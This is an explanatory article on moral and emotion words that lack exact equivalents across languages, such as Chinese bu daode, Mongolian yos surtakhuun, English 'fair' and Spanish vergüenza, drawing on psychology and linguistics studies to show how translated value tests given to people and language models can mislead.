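# Moral words without equivalents across languages, and what translated tests of AI values miss

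## What does it mean for a moral word to have no equivalent in another language?

Moral words are the words people use to praise, blame and describe conduct, such as "wrong", "fair", "cruel", "honor" and "duty" in English. An everyday moral word in one language may match two words in another, or only part of a word's meaning, or it may take at least a sentence to translate. Translators have always had to deal with these mismatches. They become a measurement problem when psychologists translate a questionnaire about values and compare the answers from Egypt and Japan. The same happens when computer scientists give that questionnaire to a language model (a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that produces text after training on a huge amount of writing) in several languages and compare the scores.

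A value test is any fixed set of questions or short stories for measuring the values of people or language models. Most tests that researchers give to models are translated tests, meaning that someone wrote them in one language, usually English, and a person or program translated them into others. In a native test, speakers of the language produced both the items and the reference answers.

### Four kinds of mismatch

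Sometimes a language has no single established word for what another language names with one, which linguists call a lexical gap. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, give the examples of the German *Schadenfreude*, joy at another person's misfortune, and the Japanese *komorebi*, sunlight filtering through trees. Languages can also lack very general words. Warlpiri, an Indigenous language of Australia, has no word for "color", according to work cited in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022).

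A paraphrase usually fills the gap, as the English glosses of those two words show, so "untranslatable" means only that no single word in the other language has the same use. Scholars disagree about how strict to be. Some count a fixed phrase as an equivalent, so they see a gap only where there is no conventional expression at all. Jung and colleagues count only single words, because otherwise somebody has to judge which phrases are conventional. Even by this stricter definition, gaps can be a minority. Their set of emotion adjectives, which left out those with several translations, had 19 Korean words with no one-word English translation and 209 that each matched exactly one English word. Whether people who lack a word also lack the concept is a separate and harder question. A paraphrase does have a drawback in a questionnaire, though. People can react at once to a familiar word, but they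 have to work out what a paraphrase describes and may react to only part of it.

In other cases, one word corresponds to several in another language. Korean has one word for cooked rice and another for uncooked rice, but none for rice in general. A Hungarian speaker translating "brother" has to choose between a word for an older brother and one for a younger brother. *Language Diversity* (2022) reports that translation programs produce Hungarian sentences that mean "my older brother is three years younger than me". Moral words can also have several translations. The University of Michigan's *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)*, a guide for survey translators, includes "reasonable" among its examples and warns against assuming that an English word always has the same translation. The right translation depends on which part of the English meaning is relevant to the question.

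Partial equivalents are harder to notice. A partial equivalent is a word's usual dictionary translation, which is correct in many cases but shares only part of the word's meaning. The Michigan guide gives an example from the European Values Study, a survey run in many countries. Spain's scores on an item about loyalty did not fit the rest of the Spanish results. The translators had chosen a Spanish word that also suggested sexual faithfulness, so some respondents were presumably answering a question about marriage. A dictionary would not have shown the translators this problem. Jung and colleagues point out that large multilingual word databases have the same weakness, because their compilers often leave out a word with no counterpart or pair it with a loose one.

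Finally, two words may cover the same cases but differ in strength or in their prototype, the set of examples that speakers first think of as typical. Suppose two languages each have a word for dishonesty that covers both lying and cheating in trade, but speakers of one think first of a liar and speakers of the other think first of a shopkeeper with false scales. A dictionary would be right to pair the words, but a question about "dishonest people" would bring different people to mind. Researchers can detect a difference in prototype by free-listing, in which they ask many people to list every example of the word that occurs to them and count which examples come up most.

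Differences in strength matter most in the answer options. The Michigan guide tells translators never to replace "extremely" with a word that means "very", because "extremely" marks the end of the scale. If the top answer is milder in one language than in another, people will choose it more readily, and their average score will be higher even if their values are the same.

### Thick words, and what a test is meant to measure

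Philosophers distinguish thin moral terms, such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate something while barely describing it, from thick ones, such as "cruel" and "filial", which both describe and evaluate. To call a son filial is to report how he treats his parents and to approve of it. A translation of a thick term can therefore go wrong in two ways. The new word may refer to different behavior, or it may refer to the same behavior without praising it. For example, a translator could easily replace "chastity", which appears in one of the questionnaires below, with a word for sexual abstinence that carries no admiration. Even thin terms, which seem easier to translate, do not always have equivalents.

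A test's construct is what the test is supposed to measure, such as concern for loyalty. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from answers to several items. An item may be a statement to agree or disagree with, or a vignette, which is a short story about an action that a person or model has to judge. The inference holds across languages only if the items relate to the construct in the same way in each language, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance.

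The standard safeguard is back-translation. One person translates the text, another who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz used an unusually careful form of this for his own value scales. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) requires at least three highly competent bilinguals. Schwartz commented on about half of the items in a typical first draft and usually needed three rounds before he approved a version. But back-translation can miss a change in meaning. A bilingual would very likely have turned the Spanish word back into "loyalty", and the item would have passed.

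### Three families of questions

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions from which each culture builds its own morality. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory is meant to explain cases like one from India, where Brahmins in a study judged it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Most Americans would see nothing wrong with either. The theory attributes the Brahmins' judgment to purity, an intuition that Americans also have but attach to other things.

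The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how strongly a person endorses each foundation. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) rewrote it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, partly because the old version had worked badly outside Western countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) One old item, about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural", had been hard to translate. The new version, MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality (the wish for equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (the wish that rewards match merit or contribution). The team began with 116 candidate items and kept 36, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the score for a foundation is the mean of its six ratings.

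In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, a hundred times per language, and averaged the ratings. Aksoy told the models to choose an option and not to apologize or use words such as "cannot". The items came from the official translations, but the instructions around them were machine-translated, and native speakers checked the result.

A companion set, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, describes small offenses, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of these stories to 21 models in English and asked how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4. Where a model's maker disclosed the probabilities of its possible answers, Kirgis weighted the three most likely ratings by their probability. For the other models, he averaged ten separate replies.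 He then subtracted the average rating that a representative sample of Americans gave the same story. A score of zero therefore means the model's rating matched the American average, which is a sensible baseline for a study in English but a strange one for a study in another language.

Schwartz's theory starts from goals and names ten basic values, among them tradition, security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. It arranges them in a circle so that neighbors go together and opposites conflict. A later version divides the circle into 19 values. One of these is "face", meaning the security and power that come from keeping up one's public image, a sense of the word that English borrowed from Chinese. In Schwartz's oldest questionnaire, respondents rate the importance of abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", each with a short explanation. His later Portrait Values Questionnaires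 describe a person instead, as in "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and respondents say how much that person is like them. The difference matters a lot to translators because the older format relies on single nouns, where a lexical gap causes the most trouble, while a portrait is already a kind of paraphrase.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers score a value by taking a person's mean rating for it and subtracting their mean over all items, as in *AI and My Values* (2026). Someone who averages 5 on tradition and 4.5 overall scores 0.5, while someone who averages 4 on tradition and 3 overall scores 1. The second person rated tradition lower but scores higher because they put it further ahead of their other values. For models, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) changed "he" and "she" to "they", collected ratings from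 1 to 6 and averaged them over two versions of the prompt.

The World Values Survey is a long questionnaire about religion, politics, family and economic life that interviewers have put to national samples in almost 120 societies since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The survey's organizers write a master version in English, national teams translate it, and often someone translates it back as a check, according to the survey catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). Each country needs a version in every language that at least 15 percent of its people speak as a first language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) counts more than 50 translations in the latest wave.

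The survey records how people in each country answered, so researchers can compare a model's answers with a country's. They ask the model the same multiple-choice question and measure how much its distribution of answers differs from that of the country's respondents. A model that always picks the most common answer scores poorly if only 60 percent of respondents picked it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested four models on 101 of the questions in seven languages to see whether naming a country in the prompt moved their answers closer to that country's.

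Even within one language, it is unclear how much any of these scores reveals about a model. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, reviewed fourteen value tests for models and found statistics on the stability of the results for only three. They also cite an experiment in which models answered a Schwartz questionnaire and completed short situations in free text. The median correlation between the two value rankings was about 0.04, effectively none. Scores from one family of tests also cannot replace scores from another. For example, no formula converts a rating on Schwartz's self-direction into a position on the scales of the World Values Survey.

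### One item, word by word

Item 17 of MFQ-2, in the authority foundation, is "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." It looks about as easy to translate as a moral sentence can be.

"Obedience" is a thick term. In English it means doing as one is told, and it carries mild approval when said of a child and less when said of an adult. The sentence doesn't specify an age, so a translator whose language has one word for a small child's compliance and another for a grown child's deference has to choose between them. "Virtue" is bookish, and in older English a woman's virtue was her chastity. A partial equivalent that also suggests chastity would shift the item toward purity. A translator who avoids this problem by writing "good quality" gets a thinner and weaker term. The translations of "important" and of "extremely" in the top answer can also be stronger or milder than the English.

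Small shifts of this kind can be enough to explain a difference in scores between languages. Each foundation has six items, so one more point on item 17 raises the authority score by a sixth of a point, or about 0.17. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in Aksoy's study, scored 3.80 on authority in English and 3.95 in Farsi, a difference of 0.15. A wording that moved the model's answer to item 17 by one point would be enough to produce that difference.

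## Do other languages have words for "immoral", "wrong" and "fair"?

Many tests, including Kirgis's, use the same word to ask about every act, so a bad translation of "wrong" could spoil a whole questionnaire, while a bad translation of "obedience" would spoil only one item. Any large dictionary offers equivalents for "wrong", "immoral" and "fair". But psychologists have counted which acts people describe with the equivalents of "immoral", and the acts often differ between languages.

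### "Immoral" and *bu daode*

The usual Chinese translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*. *Bu* means "not", and *daode* is the word for morality in phrases such as "moral education", a compulsory subject in mainland schools. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) checked this translation with 47 bilingual Chinese students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students asked to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant of it. The other 31 were asked to choose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*.

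The team then ran three studies of how people use the two words. In the first, about 600 university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. They gave 1,259 usable examples, which research assistants sorted into 46 categories. In Vancouver and Melbourne the most common example was stealing, followed by harming others, and killing was in the top ten in both cities. In Shanghai the most common were littering and spitting on the street. Beijing's answers were more varied, with unfilial behavior, rule-breaking, betrayal and adultery at about 6 percent each. The Chinese students almost never mentioned killing.

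In the second study, 480 students all saw the same 26 acts, taken from the common answers to the first study, because the first example a person thinks of may not be the one they consider worst. For each act they chose one of three labels: "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", or "not wrong at all". The table gives the percentage who chose "immoral" or *bu daode* for ten of the acts. The Western group combines Canadians and Australians, whose answers were very similar.

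| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting on a public street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16 | 35 | 75 |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2 | 14 | 60 |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Having casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Betraying a friend | 68 | 80 | 79 |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Corruption and bribery | 84 | 87 | 66 |
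| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |

The Western and Beijing percentages differed by an average of 26 points across the 26 acts. The gaps were largest for public manners, where Beijing students used the word more. The gap was also large for killing, where they used it much less. The groups nearly agreed on adultery.

To look for the reason, Buchtel and colleagues ran a third study, in which 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese labeled the same 26 acts and rated how harmful and how uncivilized each one was. The two groups largely agreed about harm, with a correlation of 0.80 between their average ratings, where 1 is the maximum. But the share of Americans who called an act immoral rose closely with how harmful it was (0.92), while the share of Chinese who did so rose with how uncivilized it was (0.83) and had little relation to harm (0.27).

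The same contrast appeared within individuals. On a six-point scale, Americans rated the acts they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful than those they called merely wrong, but only 0.69 points more uncivilized. For Chinese participants, the differences were 0.36 points for harm and 0.84 for incivility.

Buchtel and colleagues connect this to Confucian ethics, in which people develop good character through everyday courtesy, while criminal law deals with those whose conduct falls far short of it. That would explain why spitting seems a better example of *bu daode* than murder does. The explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it, and the results from Hong Kong complicate it.

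### The same word in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong students answered in Chinese. Many people there speak Cantonese rather than Mandarin, but the written characters are equivalent, so these students read the same word as the students in Beijing. If the word alone decided which acts people thought of, the two groups should have given similar answers.

In the sentence-completion study, Hong Kong's examples resembled those from the Western cities more than those from mainland China. Their frequencies correlated at 0.58 with Melbourne's and 0.40 with Vancouver's, but only 0.15 with Shanghai's and 0.22 with Beijing's, which were too weak to distinguish from zero. In the second study, Hong Kong was roughly midway between the Western and Beijing groups. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to the city's mixed heritage, particularly in moral education, and conclude that the Chinese translation can't by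 itself explain the difference between Beijing and the West.

This is good evidence that communities sharing a written word can use it differently. But Hong Kong students did not always answer like the Western group. They were the most likely of all to call casual sex immoral, at 76 percent, compared with 17 percent of the Western group. The comparison also doesn't show that language has no effect, because it is between places that share a written language. To measure the effect of language, researchers would also have to give the questions in English to similar students in Hong Kong.

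A researcher who tests a model in Chinese and wants to compare its answers with those of Chinese speakers has to decide which Chinese speakers. The two Chinese-speaking groups in the table are 33 points apart on killing.

### Other candidates for "immoral"

Another Chinese word might match "immoral" better than the one dictionaries give. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for one by free-listing. They first asked roughly 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list at least five examples of either "immoral" or "uncultured" behavior. The Chinese word used for "uncultured" was *bu wenming*, which can also mean "uncivilized".

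Of the 60 Americans who listed immoral acts, 82 percent included killing and 78 percent stealing. Only one of the 57 Chinese who listed *bu daode* acts mentioned killing. The most common Chinese answers were being loud in public (49 percent), littering (47 percent) and spitting (42 percent). Lithuanians most often named lying, stealing and killing, so their answers were closer to the Americans'.

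The two Chinese lists also resembled each other. Seven of the ten most common *bu daode* acts were among the ten most common *bu wenming* acts, and the top three were the same. The two English lists shared one act, stealing, and the two Lithuanian lists shared three.

Part of this contrast may come from the choice of the English word "uncultured". Americans seem to have taken it to be about manners, since they answered with swearing, farting and picking one's nose. When Buchtel's team asked Americans how "uncivilized" acts were, killing scored 5.02 out of 6, and the ratings correlated at 0.75 with the share who called each act immoral. An American list of "uncivilized" acts might therefore have overlapped much more with the list of immoral ones. Chinese people still think of littering and spitting when asked about *bu daode*, but the choice of "uncultured" may make the difference between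 the two languages look larger than it is.

Dranseika and colleagues then tried two other Chinese terms. One was *lunli*, a common translation of "ethics" whose parts suggest patterns in human relationships. The 52 people who listed *bu lunli* acts named insults, fighting, unfilial conduct, adultery and incest. More of these acts had an identifiable victim, often within the family. But only two of the ten most common answers, stealing and adultery, were also in the American top ten for "immoral". Spitting was still among the most common answers.

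The other term, *bu hefa*, means "illegal". It gave the best match, with four acts in common, all near the top of both lists: killing, stealing, cheating and rape. But "illegal" is plainly a bad translation of "immoral". The *bu hefa* list also contained traffic offenses, drunk driving and tax evasion, and a person who breaks a promise to a friend may have acted immorally without breaking any law.

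Chinese therefore seems to use several words where English uses one. The typical examples of *bu daode* are mostly public behavior, while those of *bu lunli* involve relationships and those of *bu hefa* are crimes. The words also apply beyond these typical examples. Cheating came fifth on the *bu daode* list, and most Beijing students in the earlier study applied the word to adultery and betrayal when they were shown those examples. Free-listing identifies a word's typical examples better than its full range.

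Mongolians coined their term for "morality", *yos surtakhuun*, early in the Soviet era to translate the European word, which reached them through Russian. *Yos* is an old word for custom, rule or etiquette, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". Newspapers and children's books now use the phrase. Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people, mostly university students, to list behavior that was either *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite.

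A third of the participants named disrespect, the most common answer on the negative list. Lying and being a burden to others came next, at 16 percent each, and only two people mentioned killing. Respect was the most common answer on the positive list, at 41 percent. A Mongolian acquaintance told Berniūnas that lying is also a way of disrespecting someone, which suggests that participants may have had different reasons from Americans even when they gave the same answers.

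These lists were short, about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. Older people or herders might also have answered differently. Still, the case is a reason to be cautious about dictionary equivalents. Dictionaries pair *yos surtakhuun* with "morality" because somebody coined the Mongolian phrase to translate that word. Back-translation would produce "morality" again for the same reason, whatever Mongolians now think of when they hear the phrase.

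### Does this mean that killing is less wrong?

All the Beijing students in the table thought killing was wrong. The 58 percent who didn't call it *bu daode* chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" rather than "not wrong at all". The mainland participants in the third study rated killing 5.86 out of 6 for harm, almost the same as the Americans' 5.97.

Participants had to judge which word fit best. English speakers would hesitate to call a murder "rude", although they think it much worse than jumping a queue. Some Chinese speakers may hesitate to call a killing *bu daode* for a similar reason. Buchtel and colleagues raise the possibility that killing seems a matter for the law, or too extreme to count as a question of morality.

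The table helps to separate those two explanations. Among Beijing students, 79 percent used *bu daode* for betrayal and 79 percent for adultery. If the word were simply too mild for serious wrongs, they should have avoided it for both. They used it less for stealing, hurting people and killing, which the police deal with. This better fits the idea that crimes belong under another heading, as does the fact that about a third of the people who listed "illegal" acts for Dranseika's team included killing. But 66 percent of the students called corruption *bu daode*, and corruption is also a crime.

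A better check is to ask about the acts without using the word. Psychologists have a method for this, based on Elliot Turiel's work on the moral/conventional distinction. Turiel and his colleagues argued that people everywhere distinguish moral offenses from conventional ones. On this view, a moral offense, such as hitting someone, is wrong even if a teacher or the government permits it, and it is wrong in other countries too. People explain why it is wrong by pointing to harm or unfairness. A conventional offense, such as wearing the wrong clothes to school, is wrong only where there is a rule against it.

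To test for this distinction, researchers describe an act and ask whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if people in authority accepted it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Turiel expected people to answer yes to all three questions about a moral offense, so researchers don't need to use the word "moral" in the questionnaire.

Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) used a version of this with 566 students in Shenyang, in northeastern China. They adapted most of their 21 stories from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Americans had rated how "morally wrong" each act in the original vignettes was, but the new study deliberately left out *daode*. Each student read three stories of one type.

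95 percent of students said that laughing at a disabled person is wrong, that it is wrong even if their society and the people they respect accept it, and that it is wrong in a country where everyone does it. The share giving all three answers was 91 percent for killing a squirrel and 72 percent for cheating on an exam. None of the stories was about killing a person, but students who condemn killing a squirrel whatever anyone else thinks are unlikely to find murder acceptable. The low percentage for killing in Beijing therefore seems to reflect the meaning of *bu daode* rather than students' views on killing.

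In Shenyang, 87 percent of students gave the full set of answers for spitting and 67 percent did for cursing, again without any mention of *daode*. By Turiel's criteria, these students treated spitting much as they treated cruelty. Berniūnas and colleagues also asked why the acts were wrong. Across all the stories, how uncultured students considered the acts predicted firm condemnation better than any of the other five reasons offered, though harm also mattered.

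That study had no American group, but Dranseika and colleagues report that the same researchers found, in separate work with scenarios, that Chinese participants condemned typical conventional offenses in this firm way more often than Americans did. The answers in Buchtel's second study, which offered three labels, also differed in more than wording. Most Westerners thought spitting was wrong but avoided the word "immoral". No translation of that word, however, would remove the disagreement over talking loudly in public, which 60 percent in Beijing called *bu daode*, while the most common Western answer was "not wrong at all".

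So the two ends of the table should be read differently. A researcher who saw only the percentages for "immoral" would find that the groups differ by about 40 points on killing, though they probably agree about it, and by almost 60 points on loud talking, where they do disagree.

Mongolian answers also change when the question leaves out the word. Violence was rare in the Mongolian free-lists, but students condemned it when asked about a specific case. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) put similar questions to 266 students in Ulan Bator. Of the 43 who read about a man punching a stranger for fun, 41 said it was wrong, and 34 of them said it would still be wrong if a trusted authority approved and in a country where everyone did.

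Some students also gave the full set of answers for acts that Turiel would call conventional. For example, 23 of 41 gave them when a student addressed a professor with the informal "you". Berniūnas and colleagues found that this was not quite statistically distinguishable from chance, so it is weaker evidence against Turiel than the Chinese results on spitting.

### The case that "right" and "wrong" are English

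Researchers who leave out *daode* still need a word for "wrong". The translators of Buchtel's middle label rendered "wrong" as two Chinese expressions separated by a slash, one meaning "wrong" or "mistaken" and the other "not good", evidently because they felt that one Chinese word was not enough.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued for decades that many ordinary English words have no exact equivalent in other languages. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she applied this argument to "right", "wrong" and "fair". According to *Australian Book Review*'s review of the book, she holds that "good" and "bad" are universal but "right" and "wrong" are not, and that most languages have no words that correspond to "fair" and "unfair".

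Wierzbicka's method starts from a problem with using English words to compare concepts across languages. *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality* (Wierzbicka, 2006) uses the example of "mind". Every language has a word for the body, she writes, but languages describe the invisible part of a person differently. The English word "mind" refers mainly to thinking and knowing. Its nearest counterparts in Russian, Japanese and Korean also have to do with feeling, wanting and choosing between good and bad. A psychologist who asks how different cultures think of "the mind" is therefore assuming the English concept.

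Wierzbicka's solution is the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a small set of concepts that she argues every language can express with a word or something like one. It includes "people", "think", "know", "want", "do", "because", "good" and "bad". The first list, in 1972, had 14 concepts. According to *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, the number settled at 65 in 2014, although critics still dispute the universality of at least one.

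Linguists use this vocabulary to define more complicated words in simple sentences. For example, to do something "on purpose" is to do it because one wants to do it. A person with a "goal" wants a certain thing to happen, thinks that it will happen if they do something, and wants to do it for that reason. Linguists can then compare the definitions of two words from different languages line by line and see where they differ.

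The vocabulary includes "good", "bad" and "do", but not "morality". Wierzbicka assumes that people everywhere think people can do good things and bad things. She would therefore ask how people in different places think about this, instead of how different cultures understand morality. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that people can have a concept without a word for it.

For "right" and "wrong", much of the evidence is historical. Wierzbicka's *Right and wrong* (2002) traces "right" back to a word for "straight", as in a straight line. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, English speakers began to apply "right" more to how people think and less to what they say. They also came to use "right" and "wrong" more as a pair of opposites, a change she connects with the Reformation and especially Calvinism. Her *"Moral sense"* (2007) makes a similar argument about that phrase.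 British philosophers invented it in the eighteenth century, and Spanish, German and Chinese have no such expression, yet biologists writing in English now describe a moral sense as part of human nature.

Some independent evidence supports treating "good" differently from most words. A paper in *Linguistic Typology*, which the NSM Approach website summarizes, examined about 100 meanings that scholars had proposed as universal. Wierzbicka's basic concepts held up much better as universals than words for body parts, natural phenomena and concrete objects, though the sample of meanings was fairly small and the conclusion was preliminary.

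One weakness of this method is how it decides that two words match. When Wierzbicka says that all languages have a word for "body", she adds that she means the relevant sense of the English word. This is reasonable, since "body" can also mean a corpse or a group of officials. But the same allowance would make it easier to find equivalents for many words that she considers peculiar to English. One sense of the French *juste*, for example, may match one sense of "fair" quite well. A critic can accept her history of "right" and "wrong" and still ask why the test should be stricter for them than for "good".

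A questionnaire also doesn't need an exact match, only words that people apply to the same acts with about the same force. Her history of "wrong" doesn't show how far its translations fall short of this. A study like Buchtel's that tested "wrong" instead of "immoral" would show it much more directly.

### The dispute over "fair"

The argument about "fair" reached a wider audience in 2009, when the economist Bart Wilson wrote in *The Atlantic* that the word has no one-to-one translation in any other language and dates from the late eighteenth century. Wilson's interest came from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, and economists like to explain this by saying the offers seem unfair.

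The linguist Mark Liberman, replying on the blog Language Log in *No word for fair?* (2009), pointed out that Wilson had simplified Wierzbicka's argument and got the date wrong. The *Oxford English Dictionary* quotes a use of "fair" from about 1300 in a sense close to "justly" or "according to rule". Wierzbicka herself accepted that "fair play" was older than the eighteenth century, and dated it to the end of the sixteenth. Liberman found the phrase about a hundred years earlier, in poets such as Robert Henryson and John Skelton, who already used it for conduct outside games.

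Wierzbicka answers examples of this kind in a passage of her book that Liberman quotes. She argued that the opposite of "fair play" was "foul play", and that the idea of rules in "fair play" came from the word "play". In her account, "fair" absorbed the idea of rules only later, so that people could speak of "fair competition" and "unfair competition". Liberman found this plausible but wasn't sure it was true. He quoted a Shakespeare sonnet to show that writers of the period also opposed "fair" to "unfair", but a reader pointed out that "unfair" there is a verb meaning to make less beautiful. Liberman agreed that the modern sense of "unfair" seems to have spread only in the nineteenth century. Early examples of "fair play" therefore refute Wilson's date, but not Wierzbicka's claim about how the word "fair" later changed.

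The evidence from other languages came mostly from the blog's readers. Several offered equivalents of "fair", such as *pošten* in Slovenian and *hogen* in modern Hebrew. A child who wants to say "It's not fair!" can use *justo* in Spanish, *juste* in French or *rättvist* in Swedish, which mean the same as "fair" in that sentence.

Translation becomes difficult when a sentence uses "fair" and "just" to mean different things. The philosopher John Rawls called his theory "justice as fairness". Swedish ordinarily uses the same word for "justice" and for the "fairness" in a child's complaint, so a literal translation would read "justice as justice". One translator chose a phrase that means roughly "justice as reasonableness". The German version, *Gerechtigkeit als Fairness*, kept the English word.

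Liberman doubted that any of this affects how people behave. Wilson had noted that average offers in the Ultimatum Game range from 26 to 48 percent of the money around the world. But researchers could produce almost as wide a range among Americans, from 28 to 44 percent, by changing the game's setup. Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that the players' language made a difference, though he accepted that someone might find some. He also defended Wierzbicka's work as serious scholarship, even where he disagreed with it.

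The comments most useful to a translator came from two readers who disagreed about Russian. One, who knew the problems of professional translators, said no single Russian word covers everything in "fairness" and that translation teachers spend whole classes on it. When airline passengers fill the lockers with too many bags, an English speaker may say "That's not fair!", but a Russian might say it's impolite or against the rules. The other, a Russian speaker, said Russian has a perfect translation, *spravedlivyj*, and then added a second, *chestnyj*. The first describes a fair outcome, and the second describes playing by the rules.

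Both readers could be right, since each sentence may have a good Russian word even if no single word fits them all. A questionnaire might then need different Russian words for "fair" in items about a fair share of the profits and a fair contest. English respondents might answer the two items alike partly because they see "fair" in both, a cue Russian respondents would not have.

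## What changes when words for shame and honor are translated?

Researchers who study morality often ask people how they would feel after doing something, as well as whether they think it is right. Someone who says they would be ashamed to cheat a customer probably disapproves of cheating. But this inference depends on what the word for "ashamed" covers in the language of the question, and languages divide the feelings that follow a failure differently.

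### Shame, guilt and embarrassment

English has three common words for these feelings. Embarrassment is usually mild and follows an awkward moment in front of other people, such as spilling soup at dinner. Guilt follows a wrong act, usually one that hurts someone else, and people can feel it even when nobody knows what they did. Shame is harder to define. One popular view is that guilty people think they did something bad, while ashamed people think they are bad. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict instead tied shame to a society's values and guilt to a person's own. In everyday English, people can be ashamed of a theft, a failed exam or their old clothes, so "shame" overlaps with both "guilt" and "embarrassment".

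Japanese *hazukashii* can mean either "ashamed" or "embarrassed", and Russian *styd* can correspond to shame, guilt or embarrassment, according to work cited in *Shame as a Culture-Specific Emotion Concept* (Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell, 2018). The Russian example comes from *Naming Feeling*, in which Ogarkova, Soriano and Lehr described emotional situations to speakers of English, German, French, Spanish and Russian and asked them to name the feeling. In Indonesia, the same shame word can describe a person who shrinks away and a person who feels about to burst and wants a confrontation.

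*A linguistic analysis of SHAME and GUILT in English and Japanese* (Diegoli, 2026) treats each emotion as a combination of parts, some common to both languages and others dependent on how people grow up.

### Shame and *vergüenza*

The usual Spanish translation of "shame" is *vergüenza*. Spaniards also use it for the feeling that stops them from speaking in public or asking a stranger for help, which an English speaker would call shyness or embarrassment. In *The Problem of Translation in Cross-Cultural Research on Emotion Concepts*, Hurtado de Mendoza (2008) asked five bilinguals to translate *vergüenza* into English. "Shame" was the most common answer, followed by "embarrassment", "disgrace", "shyness" and "bashful".

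Americans described shame in their own words, and Spaniards described *vergüenza*. Participants in each country then rated how typical 29 features from these descriptions were of their own country's word. The average ratings differed significantly between the countries for 25 of the features. Moral transgression, wrongdoing, guilt and regret were among the more typical features of shame, but Spaniards rated them much less typical of *vergüenza*. Spaniards gave higher ratings to blushing, ridicule, shyness and the presence of other people, which Americans rated much less typical of shame.

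The figure of 25 overstates how much the two words differ. Both groups thought it very typical that the feeling is unpleasant, makes a person want to disappear, and can be felt on behalf of somebody else (*vergüenza ajena* in Spanish). Most of the features that the groups rated similarly still count towards the 25, because even a small difference between two averages can be statistically significant.

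### The same stories in three languages

Questionnaires usually ask people to apply a word to a particular act, so Kollareth and colleagues tested shame words with stories. They recruited 108 students, 36 each in Boston, Madrid and Thiruvananthapuram, a city in southern India. The students in Thiruvananthapuram answered in Malayalam, where the word for shame was *nanakedu*.

Each student read six stories. In three, the main character has a mishap. He plays badly at a violin recital, wears casual clothes to a formal party, or belches in a meeting. In the other three, he does something immoral. He cheats a client, refuses to give his best friend money in an emergency, or steals jewelry. The students rated from 0 to 7 how strongly he would feel guilt, shame and sadness. The table shows the average ratings for guilt and shame.

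| | English | Spanish | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt after an immoral act | 5.75 | 5.02 | 4.52 |
| Shame after an immoral act | 4.92 | 2.46 | 1.19 |
| Guilt after a mishap | 2.06 | 1.92 | 0.98 |
| Shame after a mishap | 5.32 | 5.52 | 4.12 |

All three groups expected the character to feel guilty after an immoral act, but only the Americans expected him to feel much shame. A researcher who had asked only about shame might have concluded that students in Madrid and Thiruvananthapuram cared less about theft and cheating. Neither the guilt ratings nor a small pretest supports that conclusion. In the pretest, the average rating of how immoral the acts were was 4.77 out of 7 in English, 5.11 in Spanish and 5.62 in Malayalam.

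Back-translation did not reveal the problem. Kollareth and colleagues had used it to choose the Malayalam emotion words, and 80 to 100 percent of the back-translations matched the original English.

A second study, with 120 new students and eleven new stories about moral failures, had similar results. Americans gave guilt an average rating of 4.76 and shame 4.41. The averages were 4.61 for guilt and 2.79 for shame in Spanish, and 4.01 and 2.05 in Malayalam. Americans who rated guilt highly also tended to rate shame highly, with an average correlation of 0.60. The correlation was only 0.16 in Spanish and slightly negative, at -0.11, in Malayalam.

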